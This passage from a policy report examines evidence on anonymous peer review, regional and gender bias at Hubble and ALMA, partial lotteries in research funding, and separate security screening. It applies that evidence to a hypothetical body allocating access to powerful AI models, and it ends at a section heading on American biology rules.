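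The study's design can't fully support the claim in its title. Only the last of the five later rounds hid every name. In the other four, the PI was harder to identify, but reviewers could still see who was on the team. The analysis also had just two data points per round, one for men and one for women, for a total of 32. Other changes could also have narrowed the gap. STScI had begun warning panels about unconscious bias in 2013, a year before it first altered the forms. And since the gap was smallest among recent graduates, it might have narrowed anyway as that generation submitted more of the proposals.

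Johnson and Kirk also examined about 25,000 individual grades. Male reviewers graded women's proposals slightly worse than men's in 2013, but not in the rounds of 2016 to 2018. This is closer to direct evidence of prejudice because it compares men and women reviewing the same pool of proposals. But the "before" data came from a single round, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

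The best-known figures come from 2018, the first fully anonymous round, when women won with 12 of 138 proposals (8.7 per cent) and men with 28 of 351 (8.0 per cent). It was the first time women had a higher success rate than men since records began in 2001. Strolger and Natarajan called the results impressive, and *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) reports that the results encouraged NASA to extend anonymous review to all its facilities.

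The numbers are too small to support much. If a group's true chance of success is *p* and it sends in *n* proposals, the standard error of its observed success rate is

*√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

For 12 successes in 138, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the usual 95 per cent margin is nearly five points either way. Women's underlying chance of success could have been anything from about 4 to 13 per cent. If one of the twelve had been unsuccessful, women's success rate would have matched men's, at 8.0 per cent.

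The round was also unusual because it covered mostly medium and large requests and was oversubscribed by about 12:1, compared with Hubble's usual 4:1 to 5:1. Reid wrote at the time that it would be premature to draw broad conclusions. A year earlier, among requests of the same sizes, women had won with 6 of 46 and men with 29 of 121. That comparison is more striking, but the sample of women's requests is even smaller.

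Men had higher success rates again in Hubble's three anonymous rounds from 2019 to 2021, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of proposals for the X-ray telescope XMM-Newton that also reviews Hubble's record. STScI's summary of the 2025 round gives no success rates by gender. NASA's decision also covered the Chandra X-ray telescope and Webb, but Webb's proposals have been anonymous since its first call, so there are no earlier rounds for comparison.

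Evidence from outside astronomy is mixed. Johnson and Kirk cite a Canadian study of nearly 24,000 health research grant applications, in which women did as well as men when reviewers judged mainly the science and worse when they judged mainly the scientist. But applicants had chosen which programme to enter, so the two pools may have differed. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reviews studies of scientific journals. One animal behaviour journal published a larger share of papers with a woman as first author after it began hiding names in 2001. A later comparison of 4,865 papers in five such journals found no effect on gender bias, but only one of the five hid names.

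Women probably lost some Hubble time because reviewers knew who they were, and the reforms as a whole probably reduced the loss. The evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding names, much less that anonymity reversed the gap.

### Newcomers and regulars

Anonymity seems to have done more for newcomers than for women. Carpenter and colleagues cite a report that people who had never won Hubble time before made up about 5 per cent of successful PIs in the decade before 2018 and about 30 per cent afterwards. In the 2025 round, 41 of the 136 winners were first-time winners, again 30 per cent. *ESA Science Programme Missions* describes the same rise as a change in the success rate of early-career scientists, but the figures are shares of winners rather than success rates, and first-time winners can be senior scientists.

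ALMA had no similar jump. In 2021, when it hid all names, about 30 per cent of its successful PIs were first-time winners, much the same as in the rounds just before. A body allocating AI access should be careful with this measure. ALMA opened in 2011 and Hubble in 1990, so ALMA had far fewer past winners, and a large share of new ones was to be expected. In an AI body's first round, every winner would be new. The share also depends on how many newcomers apply, so the body would learn more from comparing newcomers' success rate with everyone else's.

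ALMA's records do show a clear effect of reputation. Until 2018, the PIs who had applied in every round got the best ranks of any group. Their advantage disappeared in 2019, when ALMA began listing each proposal's team in random order so that reviewers could see who was on it but not who led it. Hiding the team completely in 2021 made no further significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that some reviewers had been favouring famous names.

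Carpenter and Corvillón later found that the regulars' advantage stayed much smaller than before across the five rounds up to 2025. Second-time applicants had seemed to gain at first, but that improvement disappeared when more rounds were included. First-time applicants ranked worst under both systems, which suggests that much of their handicap comes from not yet knowing how to write an ALMA proposal.

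### The gap that remained

For an international body, the regional results matter more than the gender results. From ALMA's first round on, proposals from Europe and North America ranked better than those from Chile, East Asia and countries outside the partnership. Inexperience didn't explain this, because Carpenter found the same gap among PIs who had applied in at least five of seven rounds and among those who had applied only once or twice.

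Hiding names didn't close the regional gap in rankings. In 2021, East Asian proposals (from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) were as far behind as before, and Chilean ones were only a little closer. Over all five anonymous rounds, proposals from Chile, East Asia and countries outside the partnership still ranked below average. ALMA's regional shares of observing time protect its partners from most of the consequences, but protect outsiders much less.

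East Asia's ranks began to improve in 2022 and kept improving until 2025. The probability that the difference between the panel years and the later years is due to chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Chile and the countries outside the partnership have not made a similar gain.

Hubble's figures point the same way but are much weaker evidence. In 2011 and 2012, about 21 per cent of North American proposals and 20 per cent of European ones succeeded, compared with 16 per cent (12 of 75) from the rest of the world. Chance could easily explain a gap based on so few proposals.

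### Why some regions rank lower

Prejudice against foreign names can't be the main explanation for the East Asian gap, which was just as large in the first round without names. Prejudice against foreigners in general is also a poor explanation. Carpenter and colleagues examined how each region's reviewers ranked proposals from each region in 2021. Reviewers from Europe, North America and East Asia all ranked East Asian proposals below average and North American proposals above average.

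Language could explain some of the regional differences in rankings. ALMA requires proposals in English, a second language for many of its PIs, and reviewers may mark down clumsy writing even when the science is good. Polzin, Whitaker and colleagues (2025) treat working in a second language as an obstacle in its own right in *Picture an Astronomer*, a collection of advice on keeping talented people in astronomy. But many European applicants also write in a second language, and Europe ranks above average.

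Style may matter more than grammar. Carpenter borrows the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between cultures that put most of a message into words, such as the United States, and those that leave more to context, such as Japan. A reviewer who expects a blunt opening claim may overlook a proposal that builds up to its claim slowly. ALMA's first seven rounds offer slight support for this idea. East Asian proposals rose slightly in the rankings after reviewers discussed them, perhaps because discussion brought out ideas that the writing had obscured. Carpenter calls this explanation speculative.

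East Asian reviewers marked down East Asian proposals mainly in one field, the study of interstellar gas and star formation. Differences in style or language don't easily explain this, because it is hard to see why writing would matter in that field and not in others.

Resources and networks could also contribute. An applicant at a large institute can ask colleagues who have sat on panels to read a draft, and hears which questions excite the field before they appear in print. None of the ALMA studies measured this, but the timing of East Asia's rise gives a hint. It began one round after ALMA switched to distributed review. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that applicants learned what a strong proposal looks like by reviewing their competitors' work, which would explain the delay. AI writing tools came into wide use about a year too late to have started the rise. Neither reviewing experience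 nor AI tools explains why Chile did not improve as well, since its astronomers reviewed under the same rules and could use the same tools.

The last possibility is that the lower-ranked proposals really were weaker on average. The ranks can't settle this because they may themselves be biased, but the projects' results might. ALMA's regional shares sometimes admit a Chilean proposal over a higher-ranked European one. If such Chilean projects produced as much good science as the European projects that ranked just above them, reviewers had probably been underrating Chile. Papers and citations are a poor measure of good science and may have the same regional bias, but they would at least be evidence from outside the review.

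A body allocating AI access would probably face a larger gap than ALMA does, because ALMA's applicants are nearly all professional astronomers with similar training. The AI body would compare applicants as different as a Boston hospital and a district health office in Malawi.

### Remedies that do not depend on anonymity

Anonymity can only remove bias that starts with a name. It doesn't help an applicant whose proposal is hard to follow, and it may not conceal the identity of many of the body's applicants. Reid warned in 2014 that astronomers might identify one another from a list of references. A national health agency is even easier to recognise, because describing its clinics, its patients' languages and its most common diseases reveals which country it serves. A company that sells the only product of its kind is also easy to recognise.

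The body could accept applications in any major language and translate them on its own machines to keep the contents confidential. Current models translate well enough to make this cheap. It could run every application, including those written in English, through the same software so that reviewers would not associate translated prose with poor countries.

Style is harder to fix. A form with short, specific questions would help, because applicants who state the problem, the planned use and the expected benefit in separate boxes are less likely to lose marks for the order of their argument. The body could also publish successful applications from earlier rounds, with the owners' consent, and run clinics where staff comment on drafts. These steps would give newcomers some of the help that well-connected applicants get from colleagues.

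Changing the reviewers is another option. Panels at the US radio observatories treated women better after the observatory recruited more women and told everyone about the gap. Both steps are easy to copy, but they happened together, so either could have caused the improvement. In Reid's data, the mix of men and women on Hubble's panels had no relation to the results, which suggests that the recruiting wasn't the cause.

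Regional balance among reviewers also looks like a weak remedy. ALMA's panels gave each region seats in proportion to its share of observing time, so Chile had about 10 per cent. Under distributed review only 3 to 6 per cent of reviewers are Chilean, yet the ranks of Chilean proposals did not fall significantly. The body would still have good reasons to seek reviewers from poor countries, who know whether a plan for a rural clinic is realistic, but it shouldn't expect them to close the gap by themselves.

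### A trial that nobody has run

The reforms overlapped at every observatory. Hubble hid names in stages while it was briefing panels and supervising their discussions. ALMA introduced full anonymity and distributed review in the same year, and has since changed how it matches reviewers to proposals. Outside events, such as the arrival of chatbots, affected all the observatories. None of these studies is a controlled trial, so the evidence for each reform comes from comparing years that differed in several ways.

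The AI body could run a trial cheaply in its first round. Suppose it uses distributed review for all 1,000 main applications, with ten reviewers each. Applicants write anonymous proposals and put their names on a separate cover sheet. The body shows the cover sheets to 500 of the 1,000 reviewers and gives each application five reviewers who see them and five who don't. If names don't matter, each group of applicants should have the same average rank with and without the cover sheets.

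If reviewers disagreed as much as ALMA's do, and 200 of the 1,000 applications came from states without a frontier developer, such a trial could detect an effect of names on the average rank of those 200 applications as small as about a quarter of a place out of ten. Every application would have the same mix of reviewers, so no applicant could complain of being treated worse than a rival. Half the reviewers would still see names, so their rankings could carry the bias that anonymity is supposed to reduce. That is probably acceptable for one round in order to learn whether to keep anonymity.

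A second trial would measure how much results depend on the choice of reviewers. *ESA Science Programme Missions*, in its INTEGRAL study, suggests having different committees judge the same proposals. If one committee ranked a group's applications near the top and another ranked them near the bottom, the body would know that the group's result depended more on the committee than on the applications.

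### The figures to publish

We know about these gaps because STScI, ALMA and the US radio observatories examined themselves and published unflattering results. An AI body should promise in its charter to do the same, before it has any results. The table shows a possible audit of the main pool in the invented round. The body reserves 15 of the pool's 75 awards for states without a frontier developer and fills those places first.

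| Audit figure | States without a frontier developer | All other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 800 |
| Average rank (0 is best, 100 worst) | 58 | 48 |
| Awards expected from field and experience | 12 | 63 |
| Awards on rank alone | 10 | 65 |
| Awards after the reserve | 15 | 60 |
| Blocks awarded | 1,200 | 4,800 |

The first group would get 15 awards if awards were proportional to applications, but it wins only 10 on rank alone. Field and experience account for three of the missing five, and the other two could easily be due to chance. The average ranks are much more informative because they use all 1,000 applications instead of 75 winners. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points on the 100-point scale, so a ten-point difference needs an explanation. A body that published only its awards after applying the reserve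 would report perfect proportionality and miss the problem.

A pattern takes longer to appear in the awards. If awards go by rank alone, 5 per cent of the first group's applications succeed and 8 per cent of the others'. The body would need about four rounds, or two years, to have a good chance of telling a gap of that size from luck. It should therefore publish running totals alongside each round's figures, with the margin of error.

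The body should make the same table for other groups, for example to compare universities with companies and public agencies, newcomers with past winners, small organisations with large ones, and men with women where an individual leads the application. It should ask for these details on a form that reviewers never see, since observatories that guessed gender from names and web pages had to leave some people out. It should also report how many applicants each group lost at each step, from the formal checks to the ranking, the credentials check and the security screening, because a formatting rule may remove half the applications from a group that reviewers treat fairly. The audit should also cover breaches of anonymity and the regional mix of reviewers.

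If only one organisation in a country applied, a published table by country would reveal whether it was refused. To prevent this, the body could combine countries until each row held at least ten applicants, and give an outside auditor the full records under a confidentiality agreement. STScI brought in outside observers after its own smaller reforms had failed. The AI body could commit in advance to commissioning an outside study and publishing the result if a gap in average rank persisted for four rounds, after allowing for field and experience.

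## Drawing lots among proposals of similar merit

Hiding names and auditing results can reduce bias, but neither helps reviewers tell the 70th-best application from the 80th. In the invented round, the top 75 of 1,000 applications receive main awards, so the team in 75th place gets 80 blocks and the team in 76th gets nothing. Averaging ten reviewers' ranks separates strong applications from weak ones fairly well, but dozens of applications near the cut-off differ by less than the error in their averages.

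A partial lottery accepts the best applications, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a version for medical research in which reviewers would identify the strongest grant proposals and a draw would decide which of them to fund. They called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random", and argued that reviewers' biases do the most damage when a funder can support only a few proposals.

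Studies of grant panels suggest that reviewers struggle to rank proposals of similar merit reliably. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, 620 of which won grants. With different reviewers, 59 per cent of those winners would sometimes have lost, and only 9 per cent of all applications would have won every time. Adding reviewers improves agreement. *A year in metascience (2025)* (UK Metascience Unit, 2025) reports a British trial in which it rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. But *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites work suggesting that separating close proposals reliably could take 100 reviewers per proposal.

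Drawing lots doesn't raise the average quality of the winners. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) proved in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder who knows exactly how review scores relate to quality can always do at least as well by choosing as by drawing lots. Given the scores, one set of 75 applications has the highest expected value, and a lottery sometimes picks other sets, so its expected value can't be higher. The case for a draw therefore has to rest on other benefits. Panels stop arguing over near-ties, prejudice has less influence on close calls, and the funder doesn't have to trust a model of its reviewers that may be wrong.

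### The draw in the invented round

Suppose the body accepts the top 40 applications outright and rejects the bottom 890. The 70 in between enter a draw for the remaining 35 places, so each has a 50 per cent chance. A strict ranking would have given those places to the applications ranked 41st to 75th. With a draw, half of those applications win a place on average, and the other places go to applications ranked 76th to 110th.

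The 15 awards reserved for states without a frontier developer can require a second draw. If 5 of the top 40 and 12 of the 70 come from that group, the body first draws 10 of the 12 to meet the reserve. The 2 left over then join the 58 other applications in a draw for the last 25 places, each with a 42 per cent chance.

### How wide the middle band should be

Most funders that use lotteries set a minimum standard and draw among all the proposals that meet it. This is easy to explain, but Goldberg and colleagues point out that a clearly better proposal can lose to a weaker one that also passed.

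The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, developed a method that limits the draw to proposals near the cut-off. Heyard and colleagues treat each score as the sum of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and random error. From all the scores they estimate how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others, and calculate

*expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is at least as good*

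If a proposal has an even chance of being worse than each of two close rivals, and is certainly better than all the others, its expected rank is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing its true rank. A proposal enters the draw if this range includes the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on scores from five panels that had judged fellowships for young researchers in February 2020. Three panels needed no draw because there was a clear gap at the cut-off. In the medicine panel and the science and engineering panel, the method put four proposals into a draw for two places.

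The 50 per cent range was a political choice. Lotteries are controversial, so the range was kept narrow to limit the number of proposals in the draw. By a rough calculation, a body whose reviewers disagreed as much as ALMA's would have to enter well over 100 of its 1,000 applications instead of 70, even at 50 per cent.

Goldberg and colleagues' own method, MERIT, assumes less. It gives each proposal a range of possible quality, for example from its lowest score to its highest, and makes no assumption about where in that range the true quality lies. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. MERIT then sets each proposal's chance of winning to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals among the winners, under the least favourable order that the ranges allow. No proposal can win while another whose whole range lies above its own loses. Raw ranks would be a poor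 basis for these ranges at ALMA, because its reviewers disagree so widely that most ranges would overlap and the method would come close to a lottery among all proposals.

### Equal or unequal chances

A lottery with equal chances moves the arbitrary cutoff but doesn't remove it. In the invented round, the 110th application has a 50 per cent chance and the 111th has none. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested existing lottery designs on reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences, and found that changing a single review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

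They propose chances that rise steadily with the score:

*chance = w × score + b, but never below 0 or above 1*

The funder chooses *w*, which sets how steeply the chances rise, and then adjusts *b* until the chances add up to the number of places. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent.

The table applies three rules to the 35 places in the invented round, assuming that the 70 scores are evenly spaced.

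| Rule | 41st | 75th | 76th | 110th | Places won by the 41st to 75th, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17.5 |
| Chances rising with score | 99% | 51% | 49% | 1% | about 26 |

Under the third rule, moving up or down one place changes an applicant's chance by only 1.4 percentage points.

The best evidence for letting a proposal's chances rise with its score is that scores still carry some information well below the cut-off. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, to see which it should have accepted if it had had more room. Those with the highest average scores later gathered more citations than a random selection would have. Wang also tested the idea behind the golden ticket, which lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would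 reject. Papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually keen did about as well as papers chosen by lot.

Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the bad ones, so the result is stronger evidence against a very wide band than against a narrow one. Ranking may matter much less near the cut-off. When extra money let the US heart institute fund 165 grants that would normally have missed the cut-off, those grants produced about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above it.

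The AI body could start by drawing lots within a narrow band of scores, giving higher-scoring proposals a better chance. Applicants would find this weighted draw harder to check than one in which each has a single ticket.

### What applicants should be told

The Swiss foundation tells applicants in advance that it may use random selection, and has drawn papers from a glass jar in public. Applicants should also learn afterwards whether their proposals were accepted outright, entered in the draw or rejected on merit. A team that lost the draw then knows that its proposal was good enough to submit again, while a team rejected on merit knows that it has to improve the proposal. The lottery allowed the British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, to give applicants for its small grants some feedback for the first time, which it saw as one of the main benefits.

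It is less clear whether the body should publish which winners were drawn by lot. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) lists stigma among the possible harms, and a clinic that had won by lot might find it harder to get its own ministry's support. But a draw can also spare applicants embarrassment. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) describes how eighteenth-century Basel University drew its professors from a list of three good candidates, so that leading scholars could apply without losing face if they failed.

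### What happened when funders tried it

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first to use a partial lottery, in 2013, for grants to explore unconventional ideas. Wang notes that applicants to the scheme later favoured the draw by about two to one.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, held its first draw in 2017. It shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. The jury approved 17 of these directly, and 85 entered the draw. According to DORA's account, based on a talk by one of the foundation's programme directors, the draw brought in more early-career researchers, more women and more small subjects, although the mix of applicants hardly changed. The projects chosen by the jury and those chosen by lot had similar records of publications, patents and careers. This suggests that the jury's favourites were no better than a random pick from its shortlist. But the scheme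 made only 183 grants in total, some of them before the lottery began, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The British Academy introduced its draw for awards in 2022. Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and lots decide among the roughly 60 per cent that do. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage increased their share of applications from 13 to 19 per cent and their share of awards from 11 to 17 per cent.

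Their awards therefore grew mainly because more of them applied. Their share of awards was about 85 per cent of their share of applications before the change and about 89 per cent after it. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?*, added data from two of the Academy's fellowship schemes to separate the effect of the draw from other trends. They too found about 500 more applicants a year and a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

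The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, began in 2023 to select at random among proposals just below its top grade. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compared 605 applications under the old schemes with 605 under the new one. Men, white applicants and people who declared no disability did better in both periods. The gaps were smaller after the change, but not by more than chance could explain. Luck in the draw also narrowed the gap between men and women. Men finished about 2 percentage points ahead, while an average draw would have left them about 4 points ahead.

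NERC also calculated that drawing lots among every proposal judged fundable would have left the gaps much the same, because they had already formed when assessors sorted proposals into bands. If the AI body's reviewers ranked applications from poorer countries ten points lower on average, as in the invented audit, few of those applications would reach the draw.

A German foundation for innovation in university teaching held the draw before the review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 of them, invited those teams to write full proposals and funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that applicants, reviewers and staff spent 4.2 million euros' worth of time on the round, compared with 13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Women's share of awards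 rose from 38 to 47 per cent, but the earlier figure comes from a year in which the foundation took applications first come, first served, so the gain may be due as much to dropping that rule as to the lottery. Applicants split almost evenly on which system they preferred, and only 35 per cent thought the lottery was fairer than ordinary review.

A draw before review would exclude too many excellent applications from the AI body's main awards. If the draw let 150 of the 1,000 applicants through, only 7 or 8 of the 50 excellent applications would reach review. A draw could make sense for the small awards of 5 blocks, where reading thousands of proposals might use more resources than weak projects would waste.

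### What the trials could not measure

The German figures come from surveys that asked people how long they had worked. The other funders say that draws save panels time, but the British Academy, for example, doesn't say how many hours, and its fellows now have nearly twice as many applications to read. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that the evidence was too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool.

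The effect of a draw on the quality of research is even harder to establish. The British Academy's grants last up to two years, so its three-year trial was too short to judge them, and the Academy has extended it to 2028. Stafford and colleagues explain that a proper experiment would need many funders, because a call with 100 applications and a 10 per cent success rate produces only ten awards to compare, and major discoveries are so rare that a trial might have to run for decades.

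Casadevall and Fang noted in 2016, in a reply to a comment on their proposal, that lotteries create a chance to study how funding affects researchers. The 35 winners and 35 losers in the hypothetical round would differ only by luck, so the body could compare them a year later and learn how much access had helped. One round could reveal only a very large effect, such as a rise of 33 percentage points in the share of teams finishing their projects. After four rounds, the body could detect a difference of about 17 points.

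### Why facilities have not used it

All these trials took place at research funders, but a partial lottery has also been recommended for shared research facilities. Alison Hatt, who used to run programmes for outside users at two US laboratories, interviewed representatives of a dozen such facilities for a study commissioned by the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley. According to Physics Today, she recommended that facilities score proposals more coarsely, accept the top group, reject the bottom one and choose at random from the middle. Reviewers find the middle proposals hard to tell apart, and Hatt thinks some bias remains even when reviewers don't know the applicants' names.

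None of the facilities had adopted a lottery by September 2024, though Hatt found them more receptive than expected. A dozen interviews are enough to show that staff recognise the problem, but not that a draw would solve it. The body would be using a method from grant-making to allocate machine time, so it should treat its first draw as a trial.

### Objections

James Coe, an editor at the higher-education website Wonkhe, argues in *Metascience comes of age* that if reviewers can put two applications in order, the applications must differ in some way. If a gap of 0.2 marks doesn't count, why should a gap of one mark, or ten? One answer is the Swiss method, which ends the band where the scores provide enough evidence to tell proposals apart. But somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Coe is right that no formula can settle that. His objection is weaker if the chances in the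 draw rise with the score, because a slightly better application then gets a slightly better chance.

A draw could also attract weak applications from people hoping to be lucky. A quality threshold keeps most of these out of the draw, although reviewers still have to read them. Duplicate applications from good teams are a bigger problem. An institution that gets three versions of one project into the band has an 87.5 per cent chance of winning with at least one. The body should allow each project one ticket and limit how many applications an institution can submit, as NERC does. It has less reason to stop losing teams from reapplying in later rounds. A team that reaches the band in four successive rounds has a 94 per cent chance of winning at least once, whereas reviewers with the same tastes could reject it every time.

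The political objection is probably the hardest to overcome. Casadevall and Fang wrote that government agencies don't like to admit that experts can't rank proposals reliably. An AI body would have to admit this while distributing something governments regard as dangerous, and a minister whose national laboratory had lost a draw would find the loss hard to explain. A strict ranking would be easier to defend in public, even though luck also decides which proposals get the last places. The body could reply that nobody can influence a draw by bribery or lobbying. Athens chose officials by lot partly for that reason, and states that suspect one another of influencing the reviewers might value the same protection.

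### Screening before the draw

The body should finish its risk checks on all 110 applications that could win before it draws lots, so that chance plays no part in deciding whether an applicant is dangerous. This requires 35 more checks than checking only the 75 winners.

Checking every application in the band before the draw takes extra work, but it saves the body from having to take back places it has already announced. Suppose 4 of the 70 applications would fail the checks. If the draw came first, about two of the 35 winners would be among them, and staff would be under pressure to let a doubtful winner through, especially one with a powerful government behind it. If the checks come first, the other 66 compete for the 35 places and each has a 53 per cent chance. The body can also draw all 66 in order, so that if a winner later drops out, the next applicant on the list has already passed.

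## Screening for dangerous uses before and after the award

Hiding names from reviewers seems to have helped newcomers at Hubble and reduced the advantage of famous applicants at ALMA. A security check needs names, though, because whether a laboratory should get a model that finds flaws in hospital software depends on who runs the laboratory, who pays for it and whether the hospitals have agreed. If nobody saw the names, the body awarding access might give a hacking tool to a criminal who writes well. It can keep the benefits of anonymous review by having one group judge applications without names and a different group run the security check with them.

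### Separate desks

Each applicant would submit two files. One is the anonymous proposal. The other names the organisation, its owners and funders, the people who would use the model and the countries they would work from. It also states whether the project needs abilities that the public version of the model blocks. A registrar who takes no part in judging applicants would give the two files different random numbers and keep the only list that matches them.

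1. Three vetted members of staff read the anonymous proposals for dangerous details, and send any that contain them to a small panel of vetted experts instead of the ordinary reviewers.
2. Reviewers rank the proposals on merit, without names.
3. The registrar gives the screening team both files for every application that could still win, in random order and without the ranks.
4. The team clears each application, clears it for the public version of the model only, or refuses it on one of the grounds that the body has published.
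5. The registrar takes the refused applications off the ranked list, and those below them move up.

The reviewers and the screening team cannot change each other's findings. A reviewer who thinks a project is dangerous sends a note to the screening team but still ranks the project on its merits. The screening team doesn't judge whether a project is interesting. It also doesn't know whether a doubtful applicant ranked 1st or 110th, so it is under less pressure to approve a highly ranked one.

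The body should also separate the people who write the grounds for refusal from those who apply them. The Federation of American Scientists objected to the American arrangement because the director of the NSA does both. Here the member states could write the grounds, the screening team could apply them, and a third group could hear appeals.

The drawback of judging danger and benefit separately is that nobody weighs one against the other. Predicting how a virus might escape a vaccine could justify some risk, while writing better advertisements justifies almost none. For the few applications that are both risky and valuable, a small panel with security clearance could read both findings and decide whether to refuse the project or attach conditions. The panel should not be able to move an application up the list.

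### Screening everyone or only a shortlist

If a full check takes six hours, checking all 1,000 main applications in the invented round would take 6,000 hours, or about 170 working weeks. Checking only the 110 that could still win would take 660 hours. Having staff also spend 15 minutes reading each of the 1,000 proposals for dangerous details would add 250 hours, bringing the total to 910, less than a sixth of the time needed to fully check every application.

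American biology funders now divide the work in a similar way. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a researcher whose project might be dangerous writes an initial risk analysis before applying, but has to complete a full assessment only if an agency is considering funding the project.

The quick reading has to come before the merit review because the proposal itself may be dangerous. Distributed review would send each proposal to ten other applicants, so ten proposals describing how to attack a power grid or alter a virus would reach up to 100 people, some of whom might work for a hostile state. Even a well-meaning applicant could write such a proposal. A good vaccine team may explain exactly which change would let a virus escape immunity, because that is the problem it wants to solve.

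An application form could remove much of this risk by having applicants describe the purpose and expected benefit in the main proposal and put sensitive methods in a sealed annex for the vetted experts. The reviewers would then know less about how the project would work, so they would find it harder to judge whether it would succeed.

Screening only the shortlist also spares honest people from suspicion. About nine in ten applicants never reach it, so a body that screened everyone would investigate many people it was going to reject anyway.

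### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 applications are malicious, and the check catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If the body checked every application, it would flag 9 malicious ones and about 50 honest ones, and miss one malicious one. About 85 per cent of the flagged applications would be honest, even though the check is right about 95 per cent of the time.

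This happens because there are so many more honest applicants to make mistakes about. If *m* is the malicious share of applications, *c* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags, then

*share of flags that are correct = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + (1 − m) × f)*

The answer depends heavily on *m*, which the body will not know.

| Malicious applications in 1,000 | Flagged | Correct flags | Malicious applications missed |
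|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 51 | 2% | 0 or 1 |
| 10 | about 59 | 15% | 1 |
| 50 | about 93 | 49% | 5 |

With 10 malicious applications, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half of the flags to be correct.

A flag is therefore a reason to review the application again. Suppose a second examiner, who has not read the first one's conclusions, reviews the 59 flagged applications with the same error rates. The examiner would uphold the flag for about 8 of the 9 malicious applicants and for 2 or 3 of the honest ones. About three-quarters of the refusals would then be correct, but nearly two malicious applicants would get through instead of one. If the second examiner starts from the first one's file, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second review will help less.

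The body should also keep flags internal until somebody has confirmed them. Passing all 59 names to governments or to another allocating body would spread suspicion about some 50 honest organisations, which might then find it harder to get access elsewhere. A refusal that has survived an appeal is much safer to share.

Checking only the 110 shortlisted applications would wrongly flag about five honest teams, a tenth as many as checking everyone. The number of correct flags depends on how many of the ten malicious applicants reach the shortlist. If they are no better or worse than others at writing proposals, about one will, and the check will flag six or seven applications in total. But somebody who badly wants the model would probably put effort into the proposal. If all ten reached the shortlist, the check would flag 14 applications, 9 of them correctly.

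All these rates are invented. A body could measure its false alarms by investigating the people it flagged, but it would rarely find out about the malicious applicants it had passed. It could estimate its catch rate by planting fictitious malicious applications without telling the screening team. If the team caught 18 of 20, its true catch rate would probably be between 70 and 97 per cent, and planting more applications would narrow the range.

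### The committee for live smallpox virus

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories still have permission to work with the live virus, variola. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is the Russian centre VECTOR near Novosibirsk.

An international committee has overseen all research with the live virus since 1999. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's remit includes safety inspections of both laboratories and the rules for sharing the virus's DNA with other researchers. It reports every year to WHO's member states. In 2024 they endorsed keeping the virus for further research, and they plan to review that decision by 2029. WHO draws the committee's members from all its regions. The chair works at a British defence laboratory, and one member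 is a safety officer at a university in Karachi.

In *Report on work with live variola virus*, Hutson explained on behalf of the American laboratory that the committee votes every year on all work with live virus. A scientific subcommittee examines the proposals. WHO reported that the live-virus projects the subcommittee had approved for 2013–14 were all extensions of earlier ones.

The committee referred several of the harder questions, including genetic engineering of the virus and the distribution of its DNA, to a biosafety group and then to a further committee for a final ruling (WHO 2004). One proposal was to insert a gene for a green fluorescent marker into the virus, which would speed up the search for drugs. *Gene manipulation for variola?* (Walgate) reports that the committee voted in favour, but the researchers still needed WHO's approval. *7 recommendations on smallpox* (Miller)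 reports that the committee also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20 per cent of the virus's genome. This would have been a form of graded access, since only two laboratories had access to the whole virus.

The precedent is encouraging because the United States and Russia let people from other countries examine some of their most dangerous research. But the committee has only two sites to inspect, and a yearly vote is enough because most projects continue from one year to the next. An AI body could not send inspectors to 110 shortlisted applicants every six months, but it could inspect the handful of projects that need a model's most dangerous abilities, and an international committee could vote on each of those.

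### American rules on dangerous biology

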